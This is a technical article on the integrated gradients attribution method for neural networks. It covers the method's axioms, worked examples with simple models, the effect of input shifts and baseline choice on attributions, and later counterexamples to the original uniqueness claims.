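# Properties that integrated gradients violates despite satisfying its axioms

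## How integrated gradients works and what its axioms require

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's output for an actual input with its output for a chosen comparison input, and divides the difference among the input features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) presented the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, together with a set of axioms, which are properties they thought such a method should have. Economists were already using the same formula, called Aumann–Shapley, to split the cost of a shared project among its participants, and several of the axioms come from that literature.

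The model is a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. A network that classifies images returns a number for each class, so the user picks one, usually the score of the winning class. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature as its share in the prediction. The vector of all these numbers is also called an attribution. The comparison input is called the baseline and written x'. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame to a cause, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They use a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text networks.

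### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient of F at x is the list of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each one is the slope of the output as feature i changes slightly and all other features stay fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, and practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see how much that feature contributed to a prediction. Multiplying a deep network's gradient at the input by the feature values gives misleading results wherever the function has flattened out, because the slopes there are close to zero.

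The 2017 paper shows the problem with a model of one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. Only one feature could have caused that change, but its gradient-based attribution is zero because the slope at x = 2 is zero.

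The outputs of trained networks flatten in the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier preprint on the method, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier, thirty random photographs, brightening each step by step from black to full intensity. The score of the winning class levelled off in every case, for most images at about a fifth of full intensity. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction cannot have rested on those parts.

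They found the same flattening in a small language model. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model predicted "than" with probability 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, whereas integrated gradients gave that word 0.66. The integrated gradients score matches what a reader of English would expect, but this is weaker evidence than the camera test because a network may not process text as people do.

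### The formula and the proof of completeness

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input by the average slope on the way there:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and all features change in proportion. The integral is the average slope of F in feature i along that line, and xᵢ − x'ᵢ is the total change in feature i. For the flattening function above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

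If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, it doesn't change along the path between them, so integrated gradients assigns it zero however the model uses it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, which is a problem if the photograph shows a blackbird.

Any other path from x' to x also defines a path method, which adds up the model's gradients along that path. A path is monotone if each feature only rises or only falls along it. The straight line is the simplest monotone path.

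Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'). Write g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) for the output along the line. The proof then takes two lines:

By the chain rule, g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x') = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

The same argument works for any reasonably smooth path, so every path method is complete, provided the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. The 2017 paper assumes only that F is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, which is not quite enough, because a line has no volume in that space. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function's kink runs exactly along the straight line between these points,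 so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the line and the attributions are undefined.

The baseline cannot be left out. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over m evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares nine settings between 100 and 1,500 points for large language models and settles on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen.

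The 2017 paper advises users to check that the computed attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x'), and to use more points if they do not. According to *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024), the gap between the sum and F(x) − F(x') is a lower bound on the true error, because an attribution that is too high for one feature can offset one that is too low for another. The individual attributions can therefore be wrong even when the gap is small.

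### A worked example: the product of two features

The simplest model in which two features interact is F = x₁·x₂. Let the baseline be (b₁, b₂). The slope of F in x₁ is x₂, and along the straight line the second feature moves evenly from b₂ to x₂, so its average value is (x₂ + b₂)/2. Multiplying by the distance x₁ − b₁ gives the attribution of the first feature, and the same steps give that of the second:

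IG₁ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2

IG₂ = (x₂ − b₂)(x₁ + b₁)/2

The two attributions add up to x₁x₂ − b₁b₂, as completeness requires. For the input (2, 1) and the zero baseline, where every feature is 0, the attributions are (1, 1) and the output is 2.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same model at the input (1, 1). The attributions are (½, ½) with the zero baseline and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature then differs from its baseline value. They consider both attributions valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

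Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents. In x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, the first feature therefore gets 100/101 of the output, even when the two features have equal values.

### Why the authors turned to axioms

In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues were still testing the method empirically. They ranked the pixels of 150 photographs by attribution and blacked out the top 5,000 in each, a tenth of the image, in steps of 100. The class score fell further when they ranked pixels by integrated gradients than when they used plain gradients. They also measured how much of the attribution lay inside hand-drawn boxes around the object. Integrated gradients placed a larger share inside the box than plain gradients did in 82 of 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4%.

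Both results favour the method, but each has another possible explanation. A photograph with many pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. In the box test, a network may properly use an object's surroundings. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, and the test cannot distinguish between a fault in the method, a quirk of the network and a sensible use of context. By 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues had concluded that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: unnatural test inputs, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

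An axiom avoids this confusion because it concerns only the method, so whether a method satisfies it can be proved without testing any particular dataset or network. The 2017 paper concludes that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the method. This conclusion is too strong, because proving that a method satisfies an axiom rules out only the artifacts that the axiom forbids.

### The axioms and what each one licenses

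In the table below, A(x, x', F) stands for the attributions a method gives for model F at input x with baseline x', and Aᵢ stands for the attribution of feature i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. | Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x', F) = F(x) − F(x') |
| Sensitivity(a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | If xⱼ = x'ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x'), then Aᵢ(x, x', F) ≠ 0 |
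| Dummy, called Sensitivity(b) in 2017 | A feature on which the function never depends gets attribution zero. | If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(x, x', F) = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | If F(z) = G(z) for every z, then A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G) |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. | A(x, x', aF + bG) = a·A(x, x', F) + b·A(x, x', G) |
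| Symmetry preservation | Two interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values get equal attributions. | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x'ᵢ = x'ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ |
| Affine scale invariance | Rescaling or shifting a feature in the input, the baseline and the model together leaves the attributions unchanged. | A(x, x', F) = A(T(x), T(x'), F∘T⁻¹), where T turns xᵢ into c·xᵢ + d and c ≠ 0 |
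| Non-decreasing positivity | If no feature can lower the output by moving from its baseline value towards its input value, no attribution is negative. | If F never falls along any monotone path from x' to x, then Aᵢ ≥ 0 for every i |

Integrated gradients satisfies all eight axioms wherever its integral exists. The 2017 paper lists the first six. Affine scale invariance comes from work on cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues added non-decreasing positivity in 2022.

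The dummy axiom implies that the model depends on any feature with a non-zero attribution. The integrated gradients formula also implies that the model's slope with respect to that feature is non-zero somewhere on the line between baseline and input, since otherwise the average slope would be zero. A feature the model depends on can still get zero attribution because it has its baseline value, because the model depends on it only away from the line, or because positive and negative slopes cancel.

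The product formula gives an example of cancellation. With baseline (0, −1) and input (1, 1), the attributions for x₁·x₂ are (0, 1). The first feature gets zero attribution because its slope rises evenly from −1 to 1 along the line, so the negative and positive parts cancel. Yet setting that feature back to 0 while the second stays at 1 would change the output from 1 to 0, and its slope at the input is 1. In other models, a feature with zero attribution has a far steeper slope.

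This does not violate Sensitivity(a), because the axiom applies only when the input and baseline differ in one feature, and here they differ in both. *ABE* (2025), which describes a software framework for attribution, states the axiom without this condition, requiring a non-zero attribution for any feature that differs from its baseline and changes the prediction. Integrated gradients would fail that requirement, as the example shows.

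An image rarely differs from its baseline in only one feature. GoogleNet takes 150,528 numbers per image, and an ordinary photograph differs from a black baseline in nearly all of them. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) acknowledges that its proposed attribution method never produces the one-feature setting. Sarpong and Commey note that when several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them gets a non-zero attribution.

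The 2017 paper derives Sensitivity(a) from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this derivation does not hold for attribution methods in general. For example, a rule that always credits the entire difference in output to the first feature is complete, yet it gives the second feature zero even when only the second has changed. The derivation does hold for integrated gradients and other monotone path methods. They give zero to every unchanged feature, so if only one feature has changed, it must receive the whole difference.

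Completeness supports claims about totals, in the units of the model's output. This is useful when the output is itself a meaningful quantity, such as an insurance premium. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. But completeness does not determine the individual shares. For the product at (2, 1) with the zero baseline, the attributions (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) are all complete.

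Implementation invariance matters because training can produce the same function with different weights. Sundararajan and colleagues compare ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), two small networks that compute the same output for every input in different ways. At (3, 1) with the zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, give different attributions for the two. But the axiom guarantees matching attributions only when two networks agree on all inputs. Networks that agree on every photograph in a test set may still differ on the dimmed images between a black baseline and the photograph, and then their attributions can differ.

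Because integrated gradients satisfies linearity, a user who averages the scores of several networks can average their attributions too. This does not extend to non-linear steps, such as converting scores into probabilities. Lundstrom and colleagues also use linearity and dummy together to show that, for a fixed input and baseline, a feature's attribution depends only on the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature. If two models have the same partial derivative with respect to feature i everywhere, their difference does not depend on feature i. Dummy then requires the feature's attribution for the difference to be zero, so by linearity its attributions for the two models are equal.

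Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a function depends on a single feature, completeness and dummy require that feature's attribution to equal the change in the function's value. Linearity extends this result to any sum of such functions. Methods that satisfy all three axioms can therefore give different attributions only when features interact, as in a product.

Symmetry preservation, together with completeness, determines the attributions in a few of these cases. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with the zero baseline, the features are interchangeable and have equal values, so the attributions must be (½, ½). At (2, 1) the values are unequal, so symmetry preservation no longer applies. Integrated gradients still attributes 1 to each feature there because it follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. A path that first raises x₁ to 2 and then x₂ to 1 would give (0, 2).

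Under affine scale invariance, converting a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or making any similar change of unit, leaves the attributions the same as long as the baseline and the model are converted too. A user who converts the data but keeps a baseline of 0 is comparing the input with a different temperature, because 0 °C is 32 °F.

Finally, non-decreasing positivity means that a negative attribution proves the output falls somewhere between the baseline and the input as some feature moves towards its input value. For integrated gradients, this happens on the straight line between the two, and the feature is the one with the negative attribution.

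Users often take four other properties for granted, and the axioms guarantee none of them. Input-shift invariance means that attributions stay the same when a constant is added to all data and the network is corrected to keep its predictions unchanged. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed that integrated gradients with a zero baseline lacks this property. Baseline independence would mean that every baseline gives the same attributions, but the product at (1, 1) is a counterexample. Lipschitz continuity means that the attributions change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and Lundstrom and colleagues proved that this can fail in networks with ReLU units. Uniqueness would mean that no other method satisfies the same axioms. The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients claimed this, but later authors found counterexamples.

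## How a constant shift of the inputs changes the attributions

The same greyscale images can have pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, depending on the encoding. A network trained on the first encoding needs only a small correction to work on the second. Kindermans and colleagues used such a correction to build pairs of networks that agree on every prediction, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the two networks different attributions.

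The construction starts from a trained network F and a constant vector m, with one number for each input feature. Adding m to every input turns x into x + m. Each neuron in the first layer of F begins by computing w·x + b, where w holds the neuron's weights and b is a constant called the bias. Kindermans and colleagues keep all the weights and change only the first-layer biases, from b to b − w·m. On a shifted input the neuron then computes

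w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

This is the value it had before the shift, so every later layer receives the same numbers and the prediction stays the same.

The corrected network G undoes the shift and then applies F, so G(z) = F(z − m) for every input z. Differentiating both sides gives that the gradient of G at x + m equals the gradient of F at x. Changing the biases is one way to obtain G, but a convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in the image, so changing its biases cannot undo a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Adding a step that subtracts m before the input reaches the model works for any model.

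Implementation invariance does not require F and G to have the same attributions, because they are different functions. They generally return different outputs for the same input, and agree only when each receives data in its own encoding. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed a further requirement called input invariance, which says that an explanation should be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. Input-shift invariance is this requirement applied to a constant shift.

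### Why the zero baseline fails

Write IG(x, x', F) for the attributions that integrated gradients gives for model F at input x with baseline x'. On the shifted data with a zero baseline, feature i gets

IGᵢ(x + m, 0, G) = (xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂zᵢ ( α(x + m) ) dα

The slope of G at a point z equals the slope of F at z − m, so

IGᵢ(x + m, 0, G) = (xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( α(x + m) − m ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point α(x + m) − m moves in a straight line from −m to x, and xᵢ + mᵢ is the change in feature i along that line. The right-hand side is therefore the integrated gradients formula for the original network with baseline −m:

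IG(x + m, 0, G) = IG(x, −m, F)

Shifting the data by m under a zero baseline gives the same attributions as moving only the baseline, from 0 to −m. The same steps with any baseline b give IG(x + m, b, G) = IG(x, b − m, F). The two lines match point by point, so the identity also holds, apart from rounding, for the finite sums that computers use to approximate the integral.

If F is a linear model that multiplies feature i by a coefficient aᵢ, then with a zero baseline that feature's attribution is aᵢxᵢ before the shift and aᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) after it. The shift therefore changes the attribution by aᵢmᵢ. The total usually changes too, because the attributions sum to F(x) − F(0) on the original data and F(x) − F(−m) on the shifted data.

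When features interact, a shift can also move credit from one feature to another while the total stays the same. Take F = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 1), where the zero baseline gives (1, 1), and let m = (−1, 0). The input becomes (1, 1), and the corrected model is G = (z₁ + 1)·z₂, which still returns 2. Multiplying out gives G = z₁z₂ + z₂. At (1, 1) with the zero baseline, the first term contributes (0.5, 0.5) and the second contributes (0, 1), so by linearity the attributions are (0.5, 1.5). The product formula for F with baseline −m = (1, 0) gives the same result:

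IG₁ = (2 − 1)(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

IG₂ = (1 − 0)(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proved that, for products like this one, integrated gradients equals the average of what each feature adds when the features switch from baseline to input value one at a time, over all possible orders. From the baseline (1, 0), raising x₁ first adds nothing, because x₂ is still 0, and raising x₂ then adds 2. In the opposite order, each feature adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. From (0, 0), whichever feature is raised last adds the full 2, so each averages 1. The shift makes x₁ start closer to its input value, so it has less left to contribute.

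### The test on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then set m to −1 in every pixel and corrected the biases, which gave a second network for images with values from −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. A larger or newer network would have the same problem, because the identity holds for any model with the gradients that integrated gradients needs.

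With the zero baseline, the heatmaps for the two networks differed. Since −m is 1 in every pixel, the zero baseline in the second encoding corresponds to an all-white image in the first. MNIST digits are white on black, and *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) reports that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. A black baseline gives all of those pixels zero attribution. With a white baseline, they can receive positive or negative attribution, and the fully white pixels of the digit get zero.

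Kindermans and colleagues also tried a black baseline, a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the baseline shifts with the data, and the attributions matched. They then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern, and the attributions no longer matched, because a uniform baseline cannot follow a shift that differs between pixels. In terms of the original data, integrated gradients was now comparing the digit with a checkered image, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

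In the last experiment they chose the explanation first and worked out the shift from it. Their target was a drawing of a cat, and they started with a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the feature values. If sᵢ is the attribution that pixel i should get, the shift has to satisfy ∂F/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ + mᵢ) = sᵢ, so

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂F/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

They computed this for one digit and limited every entry of m to between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise the heatmap would have shown only the cat and not the digit. The cat also appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps with both the zero and the black baseline, although the shift had been designed for a different method. The formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and neither baseline contains the cat, so the cat remains in that difference.

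A person looking at such a heatmap will notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues worried more about sound and text, where nobody could spot a manipulated or accidentally misleading explanation by eye.

The table gives the results for all the compared methods except SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages another method's attributions over noisy copies of the input, and it passed the uniform shift test when the underlying method passed and failed when it failed.

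| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift | Cat shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | Passes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient × input | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference | Fails | Fails | Fails |
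| PatternAttribution | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Guided Backprop is a modified gradient, and PatternNet estimates which input patterns activate each neuron. Like the plain gradient, each method returns the same heatmap for two networks with the same weights. Deep Taylor Decomposition generalises layer-wise relevance propagation by comparing each neuron's input with a reference point. The two methods are the same when the reference point is zero. PatternAttribution, which Kindermans helped develop, is a version of Deep Taylor Decomposition that calculates the reference point from the covariance of the data, which does not change when a constant is added to all data.

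Passing this test is weak evidence that a method explains well. The plain gradient passes for every m, yet in the one-feature model that flattens out before the input, it gives the feature zero. A method that assigned 1 to every feature regardless of the model would also pass. PatternAttribution has a better claim to explaining well, but it needs the training data, and it compares each neuron with its own reference, so a user cannot name a single input that the image is compared with.

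### Moving the baseline with the data

Defenders of integrated gradients have a strong reply. A baseline is a point in the same space as the data, so anyone who adds m to every input should add m to the baseline too. Putting b = x' + m into the general identity gives

IG(x + m, x' + m, G) = IG(x, x', F)

and the attributions do not change at all, for any model and any m. This is affine scale invariance for the case where features shift without rescaling. On this view, the two MNIST heatmaps differ because one compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white image, and nobody should expect those comparisons to agree.

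Sun and Sundararajan adopted affine scale invariance six years before the paper on integrated gradients, so it was not devised to defend that method. They adopted it because the variables in an attribution problem may have no natural units or zero point. The axiom contains F∘T⁻¹ because the model has to undo the change of encoding. Lundstrom and colleagues found that earlier papers had written F∘T, which applies the shift a second time. In the product example, that would give the model the input (0, 1) and an output of 0 instead of 2.

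Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the MNIST test and called the original comparison unfair because the black baseline shifts with the data and the zero baseline does not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline too, the attributions stayed the same under a uniform shift but changed under a cross-shaped one. Tan concluded that no baseline can keep the attributions the same under an uneven shift.

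That conclusion contradicts the identity, which places no restriction on m. If the input, the baseline and the model are all shifted by the same cross, the attributions must match, so the mismatch probably comes from the experimental set-up. Tan's theoretical argument compares the network's uncertainty across a range of baselines, which seem to be only uniform images, where all pixels have the same value. A cross-shaped shift adds a cross to each of these images, so a search through uniform images misses the shifted baselines.

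The reply is therefore correct, and it shows that Kindermans and colleagues refuted a narrower property than their wording suggests. Integrated gradients is invariant if the user re-encodes the baseline along with everything else, but not if the user keeps the same numbers as the baseline. Many users keep the same numbers, often without deciding to. The software library Captum uses zeros when the user supplies no baseline, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. Many image pipelines subtract the average of the training data from every input. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Sarpong and Commey describe this average as a uniform grey image. The default baseline is then grey in a pipeline that subtracts the average and black in one that leaves pixel values between 0 and 1.

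Rescaling the inputs does not cause this problem with a zero baseline, because multiplying by a constant leaves 0 at 0. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found in simulations that a suitable baseline can compensate for encodings that are not centred on zero. The simulated data had no interactions between features, so the simulations could not show a shift moving credit from one feature to another, as it does in the product example.

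A constant shift m of the data leaves the attributions unchanged if the rule for choosing the baseline also shifts the baseline by m. The average training image shifts this way, as does an image made from each pixel's lowest value. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing attributions, which can work for the same reason. If a user always subtracts the average, any constant shift cancels and a baseline of zero always represents the average image. The results are then reproducible, but the user still needs a reason to compare a photograph with the average image. Kindermans and colleagues do not regard normalising as a general solution, because inputs can be transformed in other ways.

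The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the features are encoded, so being zero is not a reason to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) begin one of their proofs in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* by re-encoding each feature so that its baseline value becomes 0. This works for any baseline, so saying that someone "used the zero baseline" is uninformative until the reader knows the encoding. In Tan's version of MNIST, pixel values run from −0.42 to 2.82, and zero is a dark grey about 13% of the way from black to white. In patient records, zero might be an ordinary value for outdoor temperature in Celsius but an impossible one for height.

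Arguments for a particular baseline hold up better when they concern what the baseline depicts. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) defends the completely dark image, arguing that its pixels carry no information and that any image can be built up from it. This may not hold for a photograph of a blackbird, where dark pixels show the bird, but the argument is about darkness, so it applies equally whether black is encoded as 0, −1 or −0.42.

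The case for a zero baseline in text networks is more fragile. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the all-zero vector is not a valid input to such a network. They recommend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. This reason holds only in the encoding used for training, because a shift by m moves the cluster of unimportant words from around zero to around m.

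Kindermans and colleagues thank Sundararajan and Taly for feedback, but neither seems to have published a direct answer on input shifts. Sundararajan and Taly's 2018 note replies to a different criticism, that attributions barely change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The closest to an answer is the paper by Sundararajan and Najmi, which does not cite Kindermans and colleagues. They argue that neither the zero point nor the units of a feature should determine its attribution, and that users can choose a baseline to suit the purpose of the explanation. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on. They concede that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort,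 and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

Taly took a similar position in *The Explanation Game* (2019), a paper on related attribution methods, writing that reference inputs "must be consciously chosen" to fit the user's question. Both papers abandon the idea that a default baseline is enough.

### Why a near-zero baseline score does not settle the choice

The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues advises developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly F(x), so a user can read them as a division of the output itself without mentioning the baseline.

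In the product example, the check passes in both encodings. The baseline (0, 0) scores 0 in the original model and in the shifted one, where it corresponds to (1, 0) in the original encoding. A developer who follows the advice would get attributions of (1, 1) from the original model and (0.5, 1.5) from the shifted one. Other baselines that score 0 give results that differ even more. All the rows below give attributions for the same output, F = 2 at the input (2, 1).

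| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attributions of x₁ and x₂ | Change from baseline to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | Both features rise from 0. |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | x₁ rises from 1 and x₂ from 0. |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | Only x₁ changes. |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (−0.5, 2.5) | x₁ falls from 3 to 2 and x₂ rises from 0. |

The first feature gets all of the credit in the third row and a negative share in the fourth. Each row is correct for a different baseline, and x₁ = 2 is high compared with 0 but low compared with 3.

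Like these four baselines, every baseline of the form (b, 0) scores 0. The product formula gives it the attributions (1 − b/2, 1 + b/2), so choosing b = 2 − 2a produces (a, 2 − a) for any number a. Every pair of attributions that adds up to 2 therefore comes from some baseline that scores 0. For example, the baseline (−8, 0) gives (5, −3). By the shift identity, re-encoding the first feature produces the same pairs with the zero baseline. The cat experiment does the same thing with an image instead of two features.

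Even more baselines pass the check when the network classifies images. The check places one condition on a baseline with thousands of pixel values, and a good classifier gives a score near zero for "elephant" to almost any photograph without an elephant. Sundararajan and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. A photograph of a microscope that an attacker has altered very slightly can also score zero for "elephant", and if used as the baseline, it could leave traces in the attributions. They therefore added a second condition, that the baseline should "convey a complete absence of signal".

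No calculation on the model's output can test this second condition, and more than one baseline satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise also contains no objects. They prefer black because the heatmap may show edges more cleanly, which has no bearing on whether black is the right comparison.

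## Proofs that many methods satisfy the same axioms

Even with a fixed baseline, one must still choose a path from the baseline to the input. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that together would make integrated gradients the only method satisfying five axioms, but researchers later found counterexamples to both. The first claim was that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

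### How the path divides the credit

The product F = x₁·x₂ shows how much depends on the path. With the zero baseline and the input (2, 1), consider the path (2t, tᵏ), where t runs from 0 to 1 and k is any positive number. Both features only rise, so the path is monotone, and k = 1 gives the straight line. The slope of F in each feature is the value of the other, so the attributions are

A₁ = ∫₀¹ tᵏ · 2 dt = 2/(k + 1)

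A₂ = ∫₀¹ 2t · k·tᵏ⁻¹ dt = 2k/(k + 1)

| k | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (straight line) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The attributions always add up to 2. When k is large, x₂ stays close to 0 until x₁ has almost reached 2. Raising x₁ therefore has little effect, while raising x₂ at the end has a large effect, so x₂ gets most of the attribution. The attributions for k = 3 are the same as those for a straight line from the baseline (1, 0), so a reader can't tell from them alone whether someone changed the path or the baseline.

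Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, interpret attributions for the product as areas. Here, the path crosses a rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The area under the path is the attribution of x₁, and the area above it is the attribution of x₂. The rectangle has an area of 2, and a monotone path can divide it in any proportion, so the attributions can range from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

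The same idea gives a method for every two-feature model and every input if the second feature covers a fraction tᵏ of its distance while the first covers a fraction t. For any k other than 1, this method satisfies seven of the eight axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. It fails only symmetry preservation, so the argument for the straight line over these other paths rests entirely on that axiom. At (1, 1), for example, the two features are interchangeable and have equal values, but k = 9 gives them attributions of 0.1 and 0.9.

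### Why symmetry does not require a straight line

The 2017 proof considers a zero baseline and an input where every feature equals 1. If the path leaves the diagonal, some feature xᵢ is larger than another feature xⱼ along part of it. Suppose both equal a when they separate and b when they meet again. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a function that treats the two features alike and changes only during this stretch, where it equals (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a). As with the areas above, xᵢ gets less credit than xⱼ. Since the two features are interchangeable in the function, the path violates symmetry preservation.

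Lerma and Lucas found inconsistencies in this proof. For example, the function has two conflicting values where one feature is below a and the other is above b. Their corrected argument proves a narrower claim, that two features must move together along the path if they have equal input values and equal baseline values. With a black baseline, equally bright pixels must brighten together, but a bright pixel and a dim one can brighten at different rates. The path is therefore fully determined only if all pixels in the image have the same value.

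Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this freedom to construct a path on which feature i moves as

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · t^p, with p = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The exponent depends on how far the feature has to travel. Features with equal inputs and equal baselines have the same exponent and move together, so the method preserves symmetry. For F = x₁·x₂ at (1, 0.5) with the zero baseline, the exponents are 1 and 0.25, the path is (t, 0.5·t^0.25), and the attributions are

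A₁ = ∫₀¹ 0.5·t^0.25 dt = 0.4

A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · 0.125·t^(−0.75) dt = 0.1

Integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Both methods preserve symmetry and divide the same output of 0.5, but the other method gives the first feature four times as much as the second.

Lerma and Lucas had already published a different counterexample, which bends the straight-line path unless the two features are equal. At (1, 0.5), it attributes about 0.23 to the first feature and 0.27 to the second. They describe their path as monotone, but at (1, 0.1) the second feature falls below zero before rising to 0.1. The 2023 path is monotone for every input, so it is the cleaner counterexample.

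Lerma and Lucas call their own path artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without a justification. That is sensible, but the theorem that was meant to justify the straight line doesn't do so.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires that if two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions. A path method can satisfy this without using straight paths, as long as the path for the swapped case is the mirror image of the original. In their example, the path from (1, 0) to (2, 1) raises x₁ first, and the path from (0, 1) to (1, 2) raises x₂ first. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (1, 0), this method gives attributions of (0, 2), while integrated gradients gives (0.5, 1.5).

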